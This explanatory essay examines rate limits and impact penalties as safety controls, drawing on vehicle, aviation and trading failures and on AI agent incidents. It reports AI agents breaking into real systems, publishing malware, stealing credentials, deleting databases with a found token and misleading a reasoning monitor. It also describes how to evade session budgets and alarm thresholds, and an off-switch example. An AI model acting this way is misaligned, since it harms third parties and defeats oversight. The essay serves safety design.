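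A limit can also do harm without any oscillation, if the agent has time for only one action and the limit makes that action too slow. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's software restricted emergency braking in several ways.

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (the rate at which the slow brakes built up in the earlier obstacle example). In an emergency, it first held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could take over during that second, but the car did not alert her. Uber said it had added the pause because false alarms could make the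 car brake or swerve violently.

After the pause, the software braked as hard as the two limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore did not predict that she would cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. The pause took up the next second. The operator had been looking down, and according to her phone records she was streaming a television show. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

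Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 miles an hour when the pause began. A rough calculation shows what other responses could have achieved at that moment, ignoring the short delay before real brakes take effect.

| Response 1.2 seconds before the impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
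| Immediate braking at 7 m/s² | About 17 mph |
| Immediate braking at 9 m/s², about the most the car could manage on that road | Stops just short |

Removing the one-second pause would have made only a modest difference to the car's speed if the limit on how quickly braking could increase had stayed. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds.

Slowing the car even modestly might have saved the woman, because she would have had longer to get out of the way. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own automatic braking system, assuming ideal sensors. The system began to brake 1.4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the simulations. In the other three, the car was travelling at less than 10 miles an hour when it hit her. The car had Volvo's system, but it switched off automatically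 whenever Uber's system was in control.

The limits became deadly only because the software recognised the danger so late. Even with both limits in force, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, and it was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The NTSB also blamed the operator's inattention and Uber's weak supervision of its operators. It found that the rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk, and Uber has since changed that rule.

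One remedy is to relax the limit in an emergency, much as doctors allow a fast first rise in sodium for patients with severe symptoms. But a person or program must recognise the emergency, and Uber added its pause because its software couldn't do that reliably. If changes in one direction are nearly always safe, a designer can avoid the problem by leaving that direction unlimited. An insulin pump, for example, can be allowed to switch off at once. This doesn't work for an aircraft's tail, because a pilot may urgently need to move it either way.

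### Adding a limit after training

The same thing can happen when a learned policy replaces the pilot. Klyde notes that the lag from a rate limit uses up the phase margin of automatic control systems too. The risk is probably greatest when engineers train a policy without a limit and add one before deployment, because the policy has learned to control a machine that responds faster than the real one.

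Suppose a cart has to stop at a mark 10 metres away. Every second, the policy reads the remaining distance and chooses a speed. In training, the cart could change speed instantly, so the policy learned to request whatever speed would cover the remaining distance in one second. Before deployment, an engineer limits changes in speed to 1 metre per second each second. The table shows the remaining distance in metres, which is negative once the cart has passed the mark.

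| Second | No limit | Limit added after training | Best plan under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | −6 | 0 |

With the limit added afterwards, the cart reaches the mark at 4 metres per second and overshoots by 6 metres. It then comes back, overshoots by 3 metres on the other side and doesn't settle until second 19. The cart would hit a wall placed 4 metres beyond the mark, which could never happen without the limit.

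If the mark were only 1 metre away, the limit would make no difference. An engineer who tested the cart only on short trips would see no problem, just as the F-14 testers saw none until the last distance. Tests should therefore include large errors and demanding tasks, not just many ordinary runs. The first five pilots to fly the 777 had no difficulty landing it, but the precise task on the runway exposed the problem much more clearly.

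The best plan in the table starts to slow the cart after three seconds, with 4 metres still to go. To do this, a policy needs the cart's current speed as well as the distance, which is another reason to train with the limit in place and include the last delivered action in the state. If the state included the policy's last request instead, it would not directly show that the cart was lagging behind that request. An anti-windup compensator supplies this missing information.

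The flight evidence comes from human pilots and conventional controllers, so it shows that the mechanism is real but not how often learned policies would fail this way. Ahn and colleagues saw their unsmoothed policy fail on a real robot arm, which is at least consistent with this mechanism, but they didn't test the effect of a rate limit separately.

Training with a limit may not be enough if the limit later changes. The F-14's backup system cut the speed of its tail surfaces by more than two thirds, and a worn or cold actuator may move more slowly than specified. Pilots sometimes keep using their old control strategy after an aircraft's behaviour has changed, which the National Academies call "post-transition retention of pre-transition behavior". A policy that no longer learns after deployment will also keep using its old strategy unless its inputs reveal the change and its training included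 similar changes. Engineers could train the policy on a range of limits, including some well below the expected value, and test it at the lowest limit the hardware might impose.

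## Which harms pass through a limit on each step?

A rate limit compares each action only with the one before it, so it can't stop harm that builds up over many small steps, harm that starts suddenly at a threshold, or harm that nobody notices in time. It also has nothing to measure when the action is a command such as "delete this database". Each gap has at least a partial remedy, and most remedies limit something other than step size.

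### Many steps in the same direction

A rate limit restricts the size of each step but not the number of steps, so k steps of size δ can move an action by kδ. Repeated movements of this kind contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

The movements came from MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed a high angle of attack. It did this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development*, the original design could turn the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees in ten seconds, and the version Boeing released could turn it by 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser's full range is about 17 degrees, so one activation could use about 15% of it.

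The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, found that each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its current position. MCAS could also repeat the command, because it reset whenever the pilots adjusted the stabiliser with their own switches and then let go. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots reverse 2 degrees of that. After ten rounds, the stabiliser is 5 degrees out of place, as far as two uncorrected activations would have moved it.

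NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes both flights. On the Lion Air flight in 2018, one angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered every push, but they only partly countered the last few.

On the Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019, the captain partly countered MCAS's first nose-down push and fully countered the second, so the aircraft was still out of balance. The crew then apparently cut the electric power to the stabiliser and had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the power appears to have been back on. The pilots made two very short corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

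In Boeing's simulator tests, pilots dealt with a single unintended movement up to MCAS's limit, but not with several movements adding up or with the false readings and alarms that a faulty sensor would also cause. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators found Boeing never considered repeated activations.

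Boeing's revised software compares readings from both sensors and allows only one activation for each high-angle event. It also caps the stabiliser's total movement so that the pilots can still control the aircraft's pitch with the elevators and recover.

A designer can cap the total for any rate-limited agent by adding a budget over a window of w steps:

|a_t − a_(t−1)| + |a_(t−1) − a_(t−2)| + … + |a_(t−w+1) − a_(t−w)| ≤ B.

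The daily cap on sodium correction is a similar budget. For the insulin pump with δ = 0.1, a budget of 0.3 in any 24 hours would allow three full steps and then block further changes until the next day. The dose could still cross its whole range in four days, because a budget over a window is a second, slower rate limit. Only a magnitude limit or a total that never resets bounds how far the dose can move over any length of time.

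The formula also counts movements in both directions. An agent that has used its whole budget to raise a dose cannot lower it again, which could be dangerous. A designer can avoid this by counting only increases, or by not counting movements back towards the safe setting.

### Lessons from automated trading

Financial firms probably have the most experience with fast automated agents that take many small actions. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described the failure in a 2013 order.

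Knight had updated its order-routing software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had old code, which the update accidentally reactivated. That code split customers' orders into smaller ones. Because of a change in 2005, it no longer registered when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending smaller orders. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades involving 397 million shares.

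Knight's average trade was about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would have caught almost nothing. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were building up, but it hadn't connected the limit to any automatic control over its orders. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that referred to the faulty code, and nobody acted on them.

The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have automatic controls that reject orders once a firm reaches a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an obviously wrong price or size. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. The case shows that a cumulative limit must be able to block the next action. The number of losses the rule has prevented is harder to estimate, because orders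 that brokers block internally rarely become public.

Exchanges also limit how far prices can move. Since 2013, US exchanges have blocked trades in a share at prices too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5% either way during most of the day, and trading pauses if the price stays at the limit. This rules out the extreme prices of the "flash crash" of May 2010, when more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

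However, the band moves with the price. A share that fell steadily by 6% every five minutes would stay only about 3% below its recent average, and could lose 31% in half an hour without reaching the edge of the band. US exchanges therefore also measure the whole market's fall from a fixed point, the previous day's close. Trading pauses if the S&P 500 falls 7% below that close, pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%.

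These limits can have side effects. On 24 August 2015, trading paused 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, probably in part because the pauses made that value hard to calculate. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the rule could stop trading.

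Trading firms also use throttles. EU rules require them to cap the number of messages they send and to have a control that disables a trading algorithm after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Knight's system made about 1,500 trades a second. A limit of 100 a second would have cut the total to about 270,000 over the same 45 minutes, and the loss might have been around $30 million if it had shrunk in proportion. The second control would have suited this failure better because it stops the algorithm instead of slowing it down.

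### A small step past the point of no return

Some harm starts abruptly at a threshold. For example, a dose may be harmless up to a certain level and fatal above it. If people know the threshold, a magnitude limit set below it is enough. But in many tasks the threshold depends on what the agent has already done.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), give an example with a simulated shopping agent. The cart held seven items costing $469.89 in total, and the agent had to bring the total under $50 before checkout. It could remove at most five items, one at a time. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, made these choices:

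| Step | Item removed | Cart total | Lowest total still possible at checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $469.89 | $31.46 |
| 1 | $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| 2 | $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
| 3 | $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| 4 | $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| 5 | $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

The agent failed at the third step, when it removed the cheapest item in the cart. After that, even the best choices would have left it 99 cents over budget. A rule based on the size of each change would have treated this removal as the safest. Removing that item isn't always a mistake, since Pandya and colleagues' system removed it first and still finished at $40.94.

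Their system, ReGuard, is a predictive guardrail. It estimates whether the agent can still avoid failure after a proposed action, instead of judging the action by itself. In the simplest form, the designer defines a margin ℓ(s) that is negative when the agent has failed, such as the distance between a car and the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is then

V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(s_t)),

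which is the smallest margin that the agent would ever have if it acted as safely as possible from then on. If V is negative, failure is already unavoidable. ReGuard learns to estimate this value for each possible action. When the estimate shows that the agent's choice would lead to failure, ReGuard replaces it with a safer one. It is therefore a safety filter, like those based on control barrier functions, but it learns from written descriptions of the situation.

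The team trained ReGuard from a language model with about a billion parameters. In their main test, it steered a simulated car around obstacles at a constant speed, using only text.

| What chose the steering | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| A guardrail that knew every exact position | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 18.8% |
| A policy trained on another model's ratings of single actions | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training | 59.4% |

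The timing of an intervention mattered as much as the quality of the correction. In another test, the team trained a monitor to recognise only whether the next action would cause a failure, and paired it with a recovery policy that failed in only 16.2% of runs when it controlled the car throughout. The combination was hardly more successful than the unprotected agent, because by the time the monitor raised an alarm, the car could no longer avoid the obstacle. A guardrail that refused to act was no better. It had few recorded failures because it stopped the simulation, but a real car would have kept moving.

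ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover and identified only 56% of the actions that ended in failure. In the shopping test, it succeeded with seven of eight carts, the same as GPT-4o without special training, while Llama-3.1-8B succeeded with five, but eight carts are too few to show much. Pandya and colleagues note that training requires a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are unsafe. Such a simulator is easy to build for a shopping budget, but much harder for an agent with access to a company's computers.

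### Harm that nobody sees in time

A rate limit gives people time to react only if they can tell that they need to. If harm appears D steps after the action that caused it, the action can move by another Dδ before the first sign. With δ = 0.1 and a delay of five hours, an insulin pump could raise a slightly harmful dose by 0.5 before anyone knew to intervene. If nobody measures the harm, even a very small δ doesn't help.

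Four incidents at Anthropic, an AI company, show how long harm can go unnoticed. The company was testing whether its Claude models could break into computer systems. Each model had to find information hidden on a target machine, and its instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake gave the models internet access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

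The models weren't especially fast. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reports that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. But nobody was watching closely enough to stop them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April. Anthropic found these incidents only in late July, when it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached hadn't noticed anything.

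That search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. It then scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other cases as serious. A limit that slowed the models tenfold would have delayed the break-ins, but it wouldn't have made anyone look at the logs.

Live monitoring would probably have helped much more. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the records, the ones that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A different set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

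Anthropic at first accepted much the same explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that they had acted recklessly. A monitor that relies on an agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistakes, so it seems safer to check the effects directly, for example by recording which outside machines the agent has contacted.

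### Commands with no size

A rate limit needs a number for each action so that it can subtract one from the next. Commands such as "list the files" and "delete the database" have no meaningful numerical difference. A designer could label deletion as 1 and everything else as 0, but then a δ below 1 would forbid deletion, and a δ of 1 or more would always allow it.

In April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the founder, who wrote that a single request had also wiped the backups stored with the database. The company had a 30-hour outage.

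PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and decided that deletion was a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control over the entire account, and used the token to send the deletion command directly to Railway.

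Even a limit of one command a day would have allowed this. Instructions may not prevent such harm either. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that an agent from another company, Replit, had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

A delay before the command takes permanent effect is a better remedy. Railway's website already kept deleted databases for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now covers both. The company also delays the deletion of backups, because they had seemed to disappear along with the database. Railway still restored the data, as the founder confirmed in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's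 entire database* (2026).

The delay doesn't prevent an outage, since the database is unavailable until somebody restores it. Someone also has to notice the deletion within 48 hours, which is likely for a busy database but less so for an old archive. The delay applies only to deleting the whole storage volume. An agent that logged into the database and erased its contents table by table wouldn't use the delayed command, so the company would still need backups that the agent couldn't reach.

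Publishing is harder to undo than deleting. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library where most Python programmers get code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the package sent that company's login details to the model, which used them to get into a database. Removing the package couldn't undo the theft. A waiting period for packages from new accounts might have prevented this if PyPI's checks had finished before it ended, but it would also delay every legitimate newcomer.

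### Caps and rules for software agents

Cloud providers have started to sell several of these controls together. *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a gateway that checks each request an agent sends to a tool or another model. AWS gives the example of an agent that places many orders, each just small enough not to need approval. Checking each order separately would not reveal that the total was over budget.

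| Control | What it can prevent | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle on requests per second or minute | A faulty agent using up resources too quickly | A single harmful command |
| Cap on total spending | Many small purchases that exceed a budget | Harm that costs little or nothing |
| Delay before deletion | The permanent loss of data, if someone notices | Published files, leaked passwords and completed payments |
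| Rule over a sequence of actions | An agent skipping a required approval | A harmful action that someone approved, or a sequence nobody anticipated |

AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example of a rule over sequences that lets an agent sell shares only if someone approved the sale of the same number of the same shares within the previous hour. Other rules can count actions or add up amounts across up to 24 hours. Rules over sequences could have limited Knight Capital's total trades, and they can require human approval for a command that has no size.

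They can't replace a budget over a long period, however. AWS warns that the history covers only one session, and that the software sending the requests chooses the session's identifier. An agent limited to $500 per session could therefore spend $10,000 by opening 20 sessions, if it can start new ones freely. AWS's throttles apply to each user across sessions, but they count requests, computing use and connection time instead of money, and only over a second or a minute. An agent that spread the $10,000 over a day could satisfy both controls. The company using the agent would need to assign the session identifiers itself, or keep a separate spending total across all sessions.

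Adding or updating one of these rules can also reset a budget, because AWS ends the current sessions and new ones start with an empty history. The history records an action's result only after the action has finished. If a rule adds up completed purchases, an agent that sends several orders at once may get them all approved before the total includes any of them. AWS advises waiting for an action's result before sending a request that depends on it.

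A gateway also controls only the requests that pass through it. The PocketOS agent found a token that let it contact the system directly, bypassing the tools Railway had designed for agents, so no throttle, cap or rule on those tools would have applied. Narrower access would have been a more basic protection, because an agent without permission to delete the main database can't delete it, no matter how many steps it takes or how it spaces them. Abdelwahab notes that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, though it hadn't made the choice obvious.

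### Planning a route of permitted steps

So far the harm has come mostly from faults and mistakes. A policy can also learn to pursue a harmful result while obeying the limit at every step, if that result earns more reward. A rate limit can increase the number of steps needed to reach the result, but it doesn't change the reward for reaching it.

Suppose a policy earns 1 point per step at a safe setting and 2 points per step at a harmful one. The two settings are ten permitted steps apart, and the policy earns 1 point per step on the way. If it values each step's reward 1% less than the previous step's, its options are worth:

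| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Stay at the safe setting | 100 |
| Jump to the harmful setting with no rate limit | 200 |
| Get there in ten steps | 190 |
| Get there in 20 steps, with δ halved | 182 |

Halving the limit barely changes the agent's incentive to move to the unsafe setting. In this example, no δ above zero would make the safe setting the better choice for the agent, although a smaller δ would give people more time to intervene. A limit could remove the incentive if the steps in between lowered the agent's reward enough, or if its task usually ended before it could reach the unsafe setting.

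Training under a limit also rewards planning ahead, as with the cart that had to slow down early to stop at its mark. The same planning would help a policy move towards a harmful setting, and its first steps might look normal.

Claude Mythos 5 wasn't working under a rate limit, but its route to publishing the malicious package shows how far an agent can get through a series of smaller actions. It needed a PyPI account to upload the package, and an email address to open the account. The email provider it tried required a phone number, so it looked for ways to pay for one, including other people's payment credentials and cryptocurrency. When that failed, it opened the account with an address from a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Some of these steps were plainly improper, but others, such as registering an email address, were ordinary. Anthropic found no sign that the model had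 any goal beyond its assigned task.

A policy can learn to plan around additional limits. It can stay within a daily budget by spreading a large change over several days. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever the dose is 0.5 or more from its usual level, and alarms reduce the reward, training will favour staying at 0.49. AWS points out that an agent can't see the rules in its gateway, which makes them harder to evade. But a policy that kept training behind the gateway could still learn from which requests succeeded.

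A predictive guardrail is better suited to this problem because it assesses where a sequence of steps is heading, but it can detect only the harms that its designers defined and its simulator represented. Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard on agents that made mistakes, not on agents trained to get past it. ReGuard still missed many harmful actions, so a policy trained against it would probably get past it in some of the same cases.

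## How do impact penalties compare with rate limits?

An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward when an action changes the world or closes off options, however small the action was. A rate limit restricts only how fast the agent's actions change, regardless of their consequences. An agent can therefore stay within a rate limit and still cause permanent damage with a gentle push, or exceed the limit with a sudden movement that has no lasting effect.

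Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed such a penalty for AI systems powerful enough to make harmless-sounding goals dangerous. They write the AI's objective as

U = u − μR,

where u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact and μ sets the price of impact. They cap u, so that an enormous task score can't pay for an enormous impact. To define R, they compare the world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. In one version, the designers pick millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any combination of those facts. Nobody could calculate this for the real world, but later researchers found versions that a computer can calculate in small simulated ones.

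### Measuring lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, change the reward at each step to

r′ = r − λ·d(s, b),

where s is the state that the action led to, b is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the difference and λ is the weight. This is a soft penalty, and deliberately so. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable λ, the penalty outweighs the few steps saved by breaking the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

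Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s, b) = (1/n) Σ_x max(ρ(b, x) − ρ(s, x), 0).

Here n is the number of states, and ρ(s, x) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent takes from s to x by the best route. With γ = 0.99, ρ is about 0.90 for a state ten steps away. With γ = 1, distance doesn't matter, and ρ is the probability that the agent ever reaches x.

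Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extend this from reaching states to earning rewards. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary goals that the agent never has to pursue. For each goal i, the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the most reward it could still collect for that goal after taking action a in state s. It then trains on

r(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅),

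where ∅ means doing nothing. The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking a machine makes it harder to achieve almost anything that involves the machine, so even an arbitrary goal will often register the loss.

### A box against a wall

In one example, an agent moves one square at a time on a grid of four rows and four columns surrounded by walls. The agent starts in row 1 of the second column, with a box in row 2 and the goal in row 3 of the same column. It can push the box but not pull it, and it loses 1 point for each step.

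The quickest route is two moves down. The first pushes the box from row 2 to row 3, and the second pushes it to row 4, against the bottom wall. The agent can then never push the box away from that wall, because it would have to stand inside the wall. Walking around the box takes four steps.

| Where the box is | Positions it can still reach, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Away from the walls | 16 |
| Against a wall | 4 |
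| In a corner | 1 |

With γ = 1 and doing nothing for one step as the baseline, the first push has no penalty because the agent can undo it. The second push removes 12 of the 16 positions, so its penalty is 0.75λ. Walking around the box loses the agent two extra points, so it is the better choice if λ is above 2.67. If the agent later pushed the box along the wall into a corner, where it would stay permanently, the added penalty would be only 0.19λ because most of the options were already gone.

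If a rate limit with δ = 1 replaces the penalty, the agent can still trap the box. Each action is a pair (across, down), so standing still is (0, 0) and a move down is (0, 1). The first push is a change of 1 from standing still, which the limit allows. The push that traps the box repeats the previous action, so the change is zero. Walking around the box is harder because a right-angle turn is a change of about 1.41, which exceeds the limit. The agent has to pause before each of the two turns, so the detour takes six steps instead of four.

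The reverse case needs no box. Suppose the agent steps left and right over and over in an empty part of the grid. Each reversal is a change of 2, the largest possible, and the rate limit blocks it. With γ = 1, relative reachability gives a penalty of zero, since the agent can still reach every state. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove a more general result for AUP. If the agent can get between two states in at most k steps either way, and a goal pays between 0 and 1 per step, the goal's value in the two states differs by at most

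(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.97, that is at most 1 point out of a possible 33 for a move the agent can reverse in one step.

A real arm that swings like this might strip its gears or hit someone. An impact penalty discourages that only if the agent's model or learned values include gears and people, whereas a rate limit slows the arm whether or not they do.

### Choosing the baseline

Many of the known failures of impact penalties come from the choice of baseline. The most obvious baseline, the starting state, penalizes the agent even for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt doesn't save any steps. Once the customer has eaten the dish, nobody can restore the starting state. With this baseline, agents trained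 with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the dish away, a problem researchers call interference. They scored 0, where 1 means the best behaviour, while an agent without any penalty scored 0.8.

An inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. It solves the sushi problem but creates another, called offsetting. In a second world, a vase on a belt will break unless the agent lifts it off, and lifting it off earns 50 points. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty applies for as long as the vase is intact. The agent can collect the 50 points and then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Agents trained on relative reachability with γ = 0.99 did this and scored 0, while an agent without any penalty scored 0.98.

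A stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing for the last step only. The penalty counts each change once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a good one. However, comparing states after a single step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will eventually break it, the vase is still intact a step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage too, so the agent isn't penalized for it.

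Turner and colleagues' off-switch world shows how large this error can be. The agent will be shut off permanently unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal pays 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, although the agent's actual choice is between 250 points if it disables the switch and almost none if it never does.

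The remedy is a rollout. The agent predicts what would happen if it acted now and then did nothing for several steps, and compares that with what would happen if it did nothing throughout. Turner and colleagues gave this version of AUP a perfect model of each world and tested it against several alternatives.

| Method | Crate in corner | Bumping into a person | Off switch | Vase on belt | Interference |
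|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, stepwise, no model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise, penalising only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
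| AUP, stepwise, with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The version that penalised only losses failed the off-switch test because avoiding shutdown increases what an agent can do. Penalising gains as well solves this, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it also discourages useful improvements.

These are fairly easy tests for the penalties, because Krakovna and colleagues picked the best λ for each penalty in each world using a score that includes the hidden safety criterion. A designer who could measure that score in a real setting would have less need for a general penalty.

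*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes an extra reward for preserving the ability to do future tasks, designed to give the agent no reason to interfere. Extending this to worlds with random events was left for later work. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) relate the main unsolved problems of impact regularizers to basic design decisions.

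All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible default. But a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving there would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A rate limit's default is to repeat the last action, which is sometimes safer. For a patient on norepinephrine, for example, the default should be to continue the current flow rather than stop it.

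### From gridworlds to SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move and die. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. It earns nothing for the fragile green patterns nearby, and the side-effect score measures how far their final arrangement differs from what it would have been without the agent.

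They tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows one setting of λ for each task.

| Task | λ | Task score, without → with penalty | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 1 | 0.48 → 0.42 | 0.35 → 0.21 | – |
| Remove patterns | 1 | 0.70 with penalty, 0.76 without | 0.27 → 0.19 | – |
| Remove patterns near random yellow growth | 0.5 | 0.76 → 0.70 | 0.28 → 0.23 | 0.09 → 0.91 |
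| Find the exit | 0.1 | 64% → 6.7% of levels | 0.62 → 0.65 | – |

In the third task, the agent destroyed new yellow patterns as they appeared, to keep the grid close to its starting state. This is the sushi problem on a larger scale. In the last task, even a very small penalty stopped most agents from finding the exit, and it didn't protect the green patterns.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli found that AUP did better than an agent trained without a penalty. They used a single auxiliary goal. To generate it, they trained a network to compress each screen to one number and treated that number as a reward.

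| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easier version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns, easier version | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near random growth | 39% | 111% |

The simple cell-by-cell penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, where little changed without the agent, but it earned less reward. In the last task it usually earned no reward. AUP agents could also move crates and put them back with little penalty. The main caveat is that the team tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. In a separate test with a new level every time, some AUP settings still reduced side effects without losing reward.

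### How large should the penalty be?

AUP depends heavily on λ. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer earn anything for its auxiliary goals. The penalty for finishing is therefore λ, and the agent's net reward is 1 − λ, so it never finishes if λ is above 1. In SafeLife, a λ of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

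The number of auxiliary goals also matters, but its effect varies between environments. Five random goals were enough in the crate gridworld. In the much larger SafeLife worlds, one goal worked well and four or eight did worse, which surprised the researchers.

A designer could start with a very high weight on the impact penalty and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues suggest that this would reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might lower the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, and that the next reduction could skip the safe range. There may even be no safe range, because the mere news that an AI had acted could have large effects on the world.

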